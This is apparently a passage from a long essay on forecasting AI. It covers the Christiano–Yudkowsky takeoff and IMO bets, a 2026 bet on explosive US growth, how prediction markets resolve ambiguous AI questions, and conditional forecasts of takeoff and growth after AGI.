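A workable measure would have been useful, because small differences between forecasts add up over repeated questions. Suppose Christiano had given each year a 90% chance of smooth growth and Yudkowsky had given it 70%. Five smooth years would have shifted the odds towards Christiano by (0.9/0.7)⁵, or about 3.5 to 1. One jump would have shifted them towards Yudkowsky by 3 to 1. Christiano made a similar point informally, saying that someone who thinks anything could happen should be surprised each time "the boring thing happens".

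Money had seemed the most general way to identify an important development. But Yudkowsky thought regulation could stop a company from earning much from a technology able to end the world. Once Christiano understood this, he concluded that Yudkowsky's view removed many of the differences between them that would have been easy to specify.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine but said it was consistent with his model, and that he would count it in Christiano's favor. He also wanted to exclude growth from a pandemic rebound. The larger problem was that Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended. Christiano later suggested that he could concede once it was clearly too late for several years of rapid growth, for instance if output grew by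 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, but he found this unsatisfying too.

Part of the difficulty was that neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano could predict the other's forecasts. Yudkowsky named three events he thought were likelier on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a four-year doubling of the world economy, and $10 trillion of spending on training one AI model. Christiano agreed only about the second. He never expected many programmers to earn that much, and he thought people would face the main danger from AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on a model.

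Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree sharply about the last few years before superintelligence, so their dispute is real even though they failed to find a bet. But that failure means that events before those years can't lend much support to either side. Christiano accepted that their main disagreement might have no earlier consequences, but said that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't claim credit for successful predictions.

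### The Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one disagreement with a deadline. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) describes their bet on whether an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest could win a gold medal at it under set time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They staked only their reputations, and Christiano used exactly 8% and 16% to work out how much credit the winner would get.

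The evidence from each outcome depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. Measured in bits, where one bit doubles the odds, it is

Yes: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

No: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano.

Someone who had trusted both men equally would favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 after a Yes, or Christiano by 1.1 to 1 after a No. Before the result, they could expect much less evidence than a Yes would provide, because both men thought a Yes was unlikely. The expected amount was about 0.05 bits if Yudkowsky's probability was correct and 0.04 if Christiano's was. At that rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take roughly 90 to 105 independent bets.

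A commenter thought that even 2 to 1 was far too much. Christiano partly agreed, because each bettor had thought about the question for only a few hours and the bet tested those quick guesses as much as their theories.

Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. His reason was that it would suggest progress depended more on bursts of engineering effort than on steadily larger models. Combined with his 8% forecast for a gold medal, these numbers imply that he gave it about a 13% chance if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% if not. Failure to win gold would have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30% to 28%.

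Christiano also listed what the bet's result would not show. AI's Olympiad performance had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the bet couldn't test trend extrapolation. Companies had invested little in proving theorems, so the bet also couldn't test whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, which is central to his case for slow takeoff. He and Yudkowsky were even optimistic about similar methods. He thought many other questions bore on these issues, but the two hadn't found one they disagreed on.

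In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. A Manifold market on the bet resolved Yes, with Christiano's agreement. One participant in the original discussion said that by then they had lost track of which views about AI had produced the disagreement.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little because of the problems that happened to come up. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates Olympiad problems for difficulty, with 50 for the hardest. The models solved the five problems rated 5 to 25 and missed the one rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or below. An earlier Google model had already solved a problem rated 30, and a specialised Google system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. The 2025 contest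 had no problems rated between 25 and 50, where it could have tested new abilities. Epoch AI saw progress in reliability, since each model had only one attempt per problem and made no logical errors in the five it solved.

People had anticipated this weakness. Christiano noted in 2022 that AI would have four chances at gold and that the result might depend mostly on whether one of them happened to suit machines. A former competition juror pointed out that a specialised program might have scored 35 points on the 2015 problems with no hope of solving the sixth. In 2025, the models scored 35 points and failed to solve the sixth problem.

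Christiano had separately given a probability below 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which his rule usually identified as the sixth. No AI solved it in the 2025 contest. Christiano had said that an AI winning gold without solving the hardest problems would shift his view in the same direction as solving them, but by less. If the two men had forecast dates instead, the evidence would also have depended on when an AI won gold. One commenter said a win for Yudkowsky in 2022 would have changed their mind more than one in 2025.

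The Yes outcome also favours people who don't share Yudkowsky's view of takeoff. Christiano believed that most deep learning researchers would have given a probability above 16%, and early trades on Manifold were priced between 40% and 58%. A trader at 40% scored log₂(0.40/0.16), or 1.3 bits, more than Yudkowsky, which is a larger lead than Yudkowsky had over Christiano. Many of those traders may have expected AI to improve quickly and smoothly, so the bet was better evidence about timelines than about takeoff.

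### A bet on American growth

The largest of these tests is a bet that began on X in August 2026. The economist Benjamin Moll arranged it, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the agreed terms. The bet is on whether inflation-adjusted US output per person will, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, be at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old.

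The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on Yes. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 on No. At these 4:1 odds, a bet on Yes has a positive expected return if the probability of Yes is above 20%. The bet therefore shows only whether each person's probability is above or below 20%. Someone who gives explosive growth a 25% chance and someone who gives it a 95% chance would both bet on Yes.

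This also means that nobody can calculate how much evidence the result will provide, whereas Christiano could for the Olympiad. For example, if MacAskill's side thought the chance of a Yes was 30% and Moll's side thought it was 5%, a Yes would provide 2.6 bits of evidence and a No would provide 0.4. If their estimates were 21% and 19%, a Yes would provide about 0.14 bits.

Most of the clauses deal with ways the statistics could mislead. One measures growth from the previous peak, which solves a problem Yudkowsky raised in 2021. If output falls from 100 to 85 in a recession and recovers within a year, it has grown by 18% but is no higher than before. Another clause counts only humans in the population, because counting AI systems as people could make output per person collapse during an AI boom. If the growth figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for the government's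 third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions don't reopen the bet, so a figure of 15.1% that statisticians then lower to 14.8% would still count as a win for MacAskill's side.

According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett wins an earlier bet with Ted Sanders if, by 2043, either world output or world energy consumption in a single year exceeds 130% of its previous peak. Measuring energy consumption requires no price index, so it could reveal an industrial explosion that the output statistics had missed.

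A yes/no question with one threshold can't distinguish between the theories of takeoff, however carefully it is drafted. The hypothetical futures below assume that US output per person and world output grow at the same rate.

| Growth | Christiano's criterion | The 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 14% a year from 2027 to 2033, then 3% | Neither doubling | Moll's side wins |
| 16% in 2030 and 3% in every other year | Neither doubling | MacAskill's side wins |
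| 20% a year from 2030 | Slow takeoff | MacAskill's side wins |
| 3% a year until 2031, then 150% in 2032 | Fast takeoff | MacAskill's side wins |
| 3% a year until 2033, then 20% a year | Slow takeoff | Moll's side wins |
| 3% a year until AI kills everyone in 2032 | Nobody to resolve it | Nobody to pay |

In the first future, output per person rises to 2.5 times its starting level in seven years, but the people who bet against explosive growth still win. In the second, those who bet on explosive growth win because of a single exceptional year, even though output ends up far lower than in the first.

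The bet also divides people differently from the takeoff debate. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would win it for MacAskill's side if it came early enough. Yudkowsky, who expects growth to stay ordinary until the end, would agree with Moll about the growth statistics, but for different reasons. A win for Moll could mean that AI had stalled, that it had advanced but businesses had been slow to use it, or that explosive growth was about to begin.

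The last possibility is serious if growth lags behind AI's abilities. On a question listed alongside Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), 65 forecasters estimated how long after AGI world output would first exceed every previous year's by 25%. Their median estimate was 3.4 years, with a range from 1.6 years before AGI to 13.7 years after it. The 2026 bet has a lower threshold and covers only the United States, so the lag could be shorter. But if AGI arrived in 2031 and growth followed after the median lag, Moll's side would collect its winnings in early 2034, shortly before the boom.

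## What goes wrong when a question is resolved?

The parties to the bet on American growth wrote most of its clauses to avoid a result nobody intended when the statistics came in. Few forecasting questions about AI are written as carefully. The best-known one on Metaculus has about 1,800 forecasters, and its definition of general intelligence depends partly on an Atari game from the 1980s.

### Four tests joined by "and"

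*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) lists four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. The answer is the date on which someone devises, tests and publicly announces a single AI system that passes all four.

| Test | What the system must do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat by text with a program and a person | The Loebner competition last took place in 2019 |
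| Winograd-type test | Score at least 90% on sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to | Well within the ability of current models |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile (a score of 600 in 2016) from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Current models have the ability, but outsiders can't check the training data |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Learn to explore all 24 rooms of the game from less than 100 hours of play | Developers of leading models have little reason to try |

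The system must also be "unified", so a developer can't qualify by combining four specialised programs. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game.

The question was still open in late October 2026, so Metaculus had not accepted any system as passing. But a capable system may already exist. To prove that it passes, a developer would have to run a demanding chat test, disclose what was in the training data and teach a commercial model to play an old video game, with no obvious reward for doing so.

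In late October 2025, Metaculus users' median forecast was October 2027, two years away. By June 2026 it had moved to June 2028, still two years away. By late October 2026 it had moved back to September 2027, less than a year away. AI improved a great deal between the first two forecasts, so forecasters may have been waiting for something other than general progress, such as a developer willing to run the tests.

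When a question requires one system to pass four tests, its answer is the first date on which a system has passed all of them. Suppose each test has a 90% chance of being passed by the end of 2027. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four are passed by then is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all are passed or none are, it is 90%. In the worst case, where no two tests are ever failed together, it is 60%. Even a forecaster who is confident about each test therefore has to work out how the tests are related.

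Requiring a system to pass every test can make the median date much later. If four tests are independent and equally hard, the chance of passing all of them reaches 50% only when the chance of passing each one reaches 84%. If some tests are harder than others, the combined chance depends mostly on the hardest one. If the chances are 99% for the SAT, 99% for the Winograd-type test, 95% for the Turing test and 50% for the game, the chance of passing all four is 47%. Dropping the three easier tests would raise it only to 50%.

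When a question joins events by "or", a yes can be much more likely than it would be for any one of the events. Polymarket's *Nothing ever happens* was a market on whether none of five AI events would occur between 19 September and 31 December 2025. The events included a score of at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and AI being named Time magazine's Person of the Year. If each of the five had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 41% if they were independent and 10% if they were perfectly correlated. The price doesn't show which event traders think is most likely. One of the five, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, could hardly have happened, because the 2025 contest had taken place in July.

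### The stricter question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the human participants try to expose it as a machine. It must also answer questions across many academic subjects, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

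In February 2025, the Metaculus forecasters' median date for this question was April 2030. It was June 2033 in late October 2025 and February 2033 in June 2026. By late October 2026, it was November 2030, seven months later than in February 2025. The robot may explain part of this, since someone who expects AI to master all intellectual work by 2028 could still give a date in the 2030s if they expect dexterous hands to take longer.

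The list may also be too easy to satisfy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* gave a 76% chance that whatever system resolves the Metaculus question won't deserve to be called AGI, though only a handful of people had traded. Its author worried that a rigid model that can't develop new capabilities on its own might qualify. As a rough test of real generality, the author suggested asking whether anything fundamental stops the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war.

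These complaints are compatible, because a system that could run a company might fail the tests if it lacked a robot, and a system that passed them all might still be unable to run a company. Critics of the weak question similarly object that its tests are narrow and don't show that the system would be good at anything else. Its defenders answer that a single system would have to be fairly general to do four such different things without special training for each. That defence relies on the "unified" clause, which is the hardest part to check.

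### Proxies, missing tests and announcements

A proxy can stop being a good measure of the concept it was chosen to represent. In 2020, a good SAT score from images of the test pages was a reasonable sign of mathematical ability in a machine. In September 2026, AI was behind a proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported. Seven weeks later, the Metaculus question that included the SAT was still open.

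The proof would also have made it hard to resolve a question on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem. Quanta Magazine credited AI in the headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in the summary, so a strict judge could question whether AI or the mathematicians had solved it. If the criteria required the prize itself, the question couldn't resolve Yes until at least two years after publication, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits that long before awarding it.

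Sometimes an event happens but doesn't meet the question's official test. Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* drew about $1 million in trades. Its title was about an AI winning gold, but its rules named two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, each with its own conditions for a prize. Google and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, yet people were paying 99.9 cents for No in the market's last trades. Yudkowsky had seen the danger years earlier, in a comment preserved on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Under the Grand Challenge, developers were supposed to release their AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could prevent a Yes even if the technical ability existed.

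Without an official test, the developer's own announcement often has to serve as proof. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that Google took part in an official collaboration with the organisers, while OpenAI worked alone and announced its result earlier, so outsiders had to take OpenAI's word on many details. Question writers can avoid this problem by asking whether a company will make a particular announcement. In late October 2025, for example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major AI company would claim during 2025 to have developed AGI. Anyone can check whether a company made such a claim, but the forecast is then partly a prediction of what the company's lawyers and publicists will do.

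### When a side condition decides

Every month, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet on which AI model is best. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), both platforms settle these bets using the text leaderboard run by Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. They use the version without "style control", which adjusts for how length and formatting affect people's votes.

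Even so, the two platforms often produce different results. Polymarket traders choose a company, and they can win with any eligible model from that company. Kalshi traders choose a specific model from a list, which may not include the model that comes first.

| Month in 2026 | Polymarket winner | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic | Every listed model lost |
| August | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 Max won |
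| September | Anthropic | Every listed model lost |
| October | Google | Every listed model lost |

Someone who correctly picked Anthropic in July could therefore have lost on Kalshi whichever listed Anthropic model they chose. Adding up the Kalshi prices of those models doesn't give Anthropic's chance of winning, because the sum excludes models Kalshi hasn't listed.

Smaller rules could also change the outcome. For December 2026, Kalshi planned to check the leaderboard at 10 a.m. and Polymarket at noon, so a new leader at 11 a.m. would have counted only on Polymarket. The platforms also break ties differently. Under Polymarket's August 2025 rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August*, a tie between Google and xAI would have gone to Google because it comes first alphabetically.

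The weak AGI question has a side condition of this kind, a limit of ten SAT exams in a model's training data. The limit was a sensible way to rule out memorisation, but developers train large models on huge collections of text from the internet. A model could be far better at mathematics than any SAT candidate and still fail because its training data included a dozen old exams that someone had posted online.

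### The Person of the Year

In December 2025, Time's choice of Person of the Year caused a very public dispute about how to resolve markets on AI. *The limits of prediction markets* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that people had bet $55 million on Polymarket and $19 million on Kalshi on the outcome. The options included "AI", Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Time chose the "Architects of AI", which neither platform had listed as an option.

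People who had bet on "AI" and people who had bet on individual executives both claimed to have won. Bettors had put more than $6 million on "AI" on Polymarket alone, according to 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year*. Both platforms decided that the people who build AI are not AI. Lockwood notes that they disagreed about Huang. Manifold resolved *Who will be TIME Magazine's 2025 Person of the Year* in a third way, giving about 12% each to Huang, Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, and the rest to "Other".

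| Platform | A bet on "AI" | A bet on Jensen Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Lost | Won |
| Polymarket | Lost | Lost |
| Manifold | Lost | Paid about 12% |

Everyone could read the cover, so no platform got a fact wrong. Lockwood argues that many of the events people bet on are "social facts", which arise from what people do and say and can be interpreted in more than one way. More detailed contracts help, but someone still has to decide what to do when the outcome doesn't fit the terms.

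Such disputes also arise outside AI. *It's Not on the House*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes a market on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl. Traders disagreed over whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" by dancing and mouthing lyrics during another singer's show. Kalshi had taken more than $47 million in trades. Steptoe argues that a yes/no format can make a contract look clearer than it is.

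### What a clairvoyant could not answer

Tetlock's clairvoyance test separates doubt about the future from doubt about what a question means. The imaginary clairvoyant knows every fact about the future but has no special insight into what the question's author meant. If it's unclear how the clairvoyant would answer, the question needs rewriting. In the Person of the Year market, a clairvoyant could have described the cover to traders a month early, and they still wouldn't have known whether Huang counted as the winner.

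The weak AGI question does better, because most of it concerns scores and hours of play. The clairvoyant would still have trouble deciding what counts as "unified" and how a judge should treat a Turing test that differs from the Loebner competition. Even a detailed definition of a Turing test allows surprising outcomes. Under one set of rules on Metaculus, an AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five human participants, the AI may need to seem more human than only one of them, who might perform unusually badly.

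A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be of little use. Whether a company will claim to have AGI before the end of the year is a clear question, but we would learn little about how AI is developing from a correct forecast. Whether AI will transform the world matters much more, but a clairvoyant couldn't answer without asking what "transform" means. Question writers usually make a question clearer by replacing something people care about with something they can check. Each detail they add rules out a possible dispute, but it also creates another way for the result to differ from what people originally wanted to know.

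This trade-off does less harm if forecasters and readers know exactly what the question covers. It is unclear how many do. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* cited the Metaculus forecast but replaced the four tests with agreement among "industry experts". One trader bet on No because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" clause, though the experts didn't have to consider either. Another refused to bet, saying that industry experts are biased. The market price of 29% combined forecasts of at least two different events.

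### Councils and voters

One remedy is to choose judges in advance and let them interpret the question. Metaculus has a resolution council for ambiguous or contested cases, according to the Longterm Wiki. A council also lets question writers ask about things that no agency publishes, such as the share of present-day work that AI has automated, because the question can resolve to the council's best estimate.

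The forecast then depends on the council's judgment as well as on the facts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI will exist by some date, and the council will reach the right verdict 90% of the time whether it exists or not. The chance of a Yes is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

Half of that comes from the chance that the council will be wrong. For rare events, even careful judges can distort the forecast. The council may also know no more than the forecasters about some matters, such as how much risk a past training run carried.

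The judges must also have no stake in the result. Polymarket sends its contested markets to UMA, where holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on the answer. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* explains that anyone can propose an outcome, and the token holders vote once others have challenged it twice. A Wall Street Journal investigation, described in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), found that in most disputed markets more than half the votes came from the ten largest wallets, and that some voters held positions in the markets they were judging. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put the trading volume in disputed Polymarket events at $972 million.

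Wen and colleagues tested whether language models with web access could resolve questions as well as the token holders. A model has the advantage of having no money in the market. But if some token holders are judging their own bets, a model's agreement with them is a poor measure of whether it is right.

### Several questions, or part of an answer

An author who can't find one good operationalization can use several. Readers would learn more from the weak AGI question if Metaculus also published a date for each of its four tests, because they could then see which test was delaying the overall date.

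Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when AI will learn the game in less than 30 minutes, a 200th of the time that the weak AGI question allows. In November 2025 the estimate was 29 April 2026, about a year and a half before the date for weak AGI. If both forecasts were sensible, the game alone wasn't the obstacle, and forecasters must have expected a delay before someone met the other weak AGI requirements in the same system, or before anyone announced the result. The comparison is rough, because only 62 people had answered the question about the game, while about 1,700 had answered the one about weak AGI.

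Asking several versions of a question also has drawbacks. Each version gets fewer forecasters, and people can later quote whichever one suits them, as writers did with the two dates from the survey of AI researchers.

Fractional resolution keeps one question but allows an answer between Yes and No. Manifold resolved its Person of the Year market this way, with a split that roughly matched an equal share for each of the eight people on one of Time's covers. The creator of Manifold's strong AGI market similarly plans to poll a few AI safety researchers if the case is unclear and use the average of their answers.

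The Brier score still works if the outcome y is a fraction. A forecaster who reports p scores (p − y)², and gets the best expected score by reporting the expected value of y. If 60% of a panel calls a system AGI, someone who forecast 60% scores zero, the best possible score. If one judge changes their mind, the result moves slightly rather than reversing.

The drawback is that a forecast no longer has one clear meaning. One person may be certain that the panel will split evenly, while another thinks it will be unanimous but has no idea which way, and both will answer 50%. If each is right about the panel, the first scores 0 and the second 0.25. A reader who sees only "50%" can't tell whether the forecaster expects the panel to disagree over definitions or is uncertain about AI.

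### Letting AI write and resolve the questions

People could produce many more operationalizations if AI did the work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that does most of it. They gave AI agents 2,500 short texts, mainly news articles, and had them research each topic online and draft questions. Other agents kept only the questions that they rated "great" for both quality and clarity and that they thought an AI could resolve. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 remained after this filtering and the removal of duplicates.

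A few months later, three copies of an agent running Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answer to each question to resolve it. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further verdict on those. An expert forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen results by hand.

| Check of 100 questions | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong Yes or No | 2 |
| Resolved Yes or No but should have been annulled | 2 |
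| Should have been annulled, in total | 3 |

From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system resolves 4.9% of questions wrongly and that 3.9% of its questions need annulling. These estimates are slightly above the observed rates of 4% and 3% because the calculation initially assumes that every error rate is equally likely, which adds one failure and one success to the count. They compare the 3.9% with an annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus and conclude that their questions are at least as good as human-written ones.

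The evidence for that is thin. With only 100 checks, the 95% interval for the annulment rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure. Outside experts who read 149 of the questions thought 12 (8%) were too ambiguous or flawed to resolve properly. The questions were also easier to write well than most on Metaculus. They covered drug approvals, hurricanes, court cases and the like, and they all ended within about three months, so their authors had a far shorter period to plan for than Anthony did in 2020.

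An error rate of a few percent matters much more for unlikely events than for questions with even odds. If 2% of verdicts are wrong, whether the right answer is Yes or No, a question about an event with a 2% chance will resolve Yes about 3.9% of the time, and half of those Yes verdicts will be false.

The agents also tended to err when a database required someone to fill in a form, or when they had to confirm that an obscure event had not happened. On its own, the Gemini agent would have annulled no questions, because it tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's criteria allowed the source. In one case it looked at the current version of a government page, while Opus, given some instructions, found archived copies from the right dates.

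Questions about AGI combine these difficulties. A judge who keeps the weak AGI question open has to decide that no system has passed the tests, even though the lack of evidence most likely means that nobody has run them. An AI judge could search for evidence of a pass more often than volunteers would, and it could flag unclear wording before anyone makes a forecast, but neither would have settled whether Jensen Huang was Person of the Year.

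### The same faults in numeric questions

Replacing yes/no questions with numeric ones fixes few of these problems. In the check by Bosse and colleagues, all three questions that should have been annulled depended on unavailable data, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped the collection. Many of the system's yes/no questions were about whether a number would meet a cut-off, such as whether the United States would have at least 2,000 measles cases in 2025. Resolving a question about the number of cases would have required the same source.

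Numeric proxies can also become poor measures of progress. A Metaculus question about the best score on ARC-AGI-2 had a median forecast of 96.5. A score that high would leave little room to measure further progress, because the maximum is 100. Another Metaculus question was about the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 31 August 2026. The index combines several benchmarks, so its publisher could change the answer by changing the mix.

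A numeric question records near misses. Metaculus could ask how many of Anthony's four tests any single system will have passed by the end of 2027, instead of asking when one system will pass all four. A result of three would then look different from a result of zero, whereas the present question would be open in both cases. But a test would count only if somebody had run it.

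## Do conditional questions do better?

Conditional questions are more useful for discussing takeoff than asking for a single probability of "fast" or "slow", because they let people who disagree about when AGI will arrive compare what they expect to happen afterwards. But forecasters often give inconsistent answers to related conditional questions, and people can easily mistake a forecast of what will happen if an event occurs for a forecast of what the event would cause.

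### Arrival and aftermath

The main example is Metaculus' question about how many months will pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Someone who expects weak AGI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2045 can give the same answer if they accept the same criteria for it. The median forecast was 42.2 months in November 2024. At one point in the second half of 2025, it was 36.4 months, according to the figures listed beside Anthony's question on weak AGI.

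| Date | Median (months) | Middle half (months) | Approximate chance of less than 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1–141.6 | 38% |
| July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.15–120 | 45% |
| Later in 2025 | 36.4 | 9.73–164 | 42% |
| October 2026 | 28.1 | 8.45–117 | 46% |

The last column estimates what a yes/no question would have shown, using a lognormal curve through the median and the lower quartile. Forecasters put a quarter of the probability below 8.5 months and a quarter above 9.75 years, but a reader who saw only the 46% might suppose that they expect takeoff to last close to two years. In July 2025, Metaculus also showed a 1.2% chance of less than a day and a 12.1% chance of more than 50 years. The chance of more than 50 years had risen slightly from 10.7% in November 2024, even though the median had fallen by a year, and a yes/no answer would have shown only the shift towards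 faster takeoff.

The forecast also depends on the end point. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligent AI 32.6 months after weak AGI, but they expected a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions, after 22.4 months.

Readers can't get a date for superintelligence by adding the median length of takeoff to the median date for weak AGI. Suppose the wait for weak AGI and the takeoff after it each have a 60% chance of lasting 1 year and a 40% chance of lasting 10. Each has a median of 1 year, so the medians add up to 2 years. If the two are independent, the total has a 36% chance of being 2 years, a 48% chance of being 11 and a 16% chance of being 20, so its median is 11 years. If a short wait always leads to a short takeoff, the median total is 2 years.

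To find out which is closer to forecasters' beliefs, a platform would have to ask about takeoff separately for early and late arrival dates. Metaculus has asked about existential risk this way. In October 2025, the forecasts were 40% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, and 29% if it arrives in the 2030s.

### Growth after AGI

Metaculus forecasters gave a 58% chance that world output will grow by at least 30% in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI is developed. But in October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for growth five years after AGI was only 7.4%, with an interquartile range of 3.4% to 11.6%.

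Both could be right if the explosive year usually comes more than five years after AGI. But in January 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) was that growth would reach 25% four years after AGI. For both to be right, growth would then have to fall sharply by year five.

The wording is a better explanation. The five-year question is about "average annual" growth, which could mean the average over the whole period. If growth were 30% in one year and 3% in each of the other four, it would average 7.9% a year, close to the median forecast.

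The crowds and conditions also differ. The 58% came from 174 people and the 7.4% from 35. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world’s real average annual* (2024), the median in June 2025 was 9.45% and the upper quartile was 23.3%. By October 2026 the upper quartile had halved, although the number of forecasters had risen only from 32 to 35. The question is due to resolve at the start of 2036, which allows five years after AGI only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031, while the 58% question runs until 2100.

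A further comparison suggests that the answer to the timing question is the outlier. In October 2025, the median date for the first general AI system was June 2033. Adding the latest median delay of 3.4 years before 25% growth gives late 2036, but the median date for the first year of 30% growth was January 2055. The 58% estimate fits that date much better. Forecasters gave a 75% chance of general AI by mid-2045, so the chance of a year of 30% growth by mid-2060 should be at least about 44% (0.75 × 0.58). Asking how many years something will take encourages people to assume that it will happen. The two-part format that the Forecasting Research Institute used for AGI avoids this.

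Researchers can prevent some of these mismatches by asking the same people all the related questions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists to forecast US economic growth in 2025–2029, both overall and under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

| Scenario | Average probability | Median growth forecast |
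|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Weighting the growth forecasts by these probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as the economists' median overall forecast. The conditional answers show that economists expect substantial AI progress but small effects on growth. Even for 2045–2049, their median forecast under the rapid scenario was 3.5%. Someone who saw only the 2.5% might conclude instead that they doubt AI will improve much.

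Metaculus forecasters seem to imagine a much more disruptive AGI than the economists do. Their median forecast was that 39.7% of Americans would be in work five years after AGI, though only 28 people answered. The economists' median forecasts for 2050 under the rapid scenario were that 55% of adults would be in the labour force and 6% of those would be unemployed, which implies about 52% in work.

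### When a model gives a different answer

A much larger mismatch appeared in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over four months in 2022. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute later put some of the tournament's forecasts into an Epoch AI model that estimates how much computing power developers would need to train transformative AI and when they could afford it.

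| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly algorithmic progress, in powers of ten | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2070, from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070, asked directly | | 3.75% | 16% |

The model may be wrong. The direct question defined transformative AI as AI in a world where output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak. Developers could train very capable AI decades before businesses used it widely enough to raise output that much. Hadshar also kept most of Epoch AI's other assumptions, including those about the computing power required, and Epoch AI did not present the model's results as its staff's overall view. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* makes the general point that people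 can fill in their own probabilities for someone else's breakdown of a question, but often disagree because they would break it down differently. So perhaps no superforecaster believed the 53% figure.

The direct answer may also be wrong. The superforecasters' inputs were already cautious, and at least one was probably too low. They expected the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated $60 million for 2023. Correcting this would widen the gap. Their direct answers were also unstable. During the tournament, they gave a median 2.75% chance of 15% growth by 2100. In a survey afterwards, they gave 3.75% by 2070, although a later deadline can't make the event less likely.

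A conditional question would help to choose between the two readings. Suppose a superforecaster accepts a 53% chance that developers can train such AI by 2070, and thinks 15% growth would require it. If their direct answer for such growth by 2070 is 3.75%, the implied chance given that the AI exists is 0.0375/0.53, or about 7%. The corresponding figure for the experts is 25%. A superforecaster who agrees with the 7% is consistent and doubts that capable AI would cause explosive growth. One who would say 50% has to change either the 53% or the 3.75%.

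### Conditional trees

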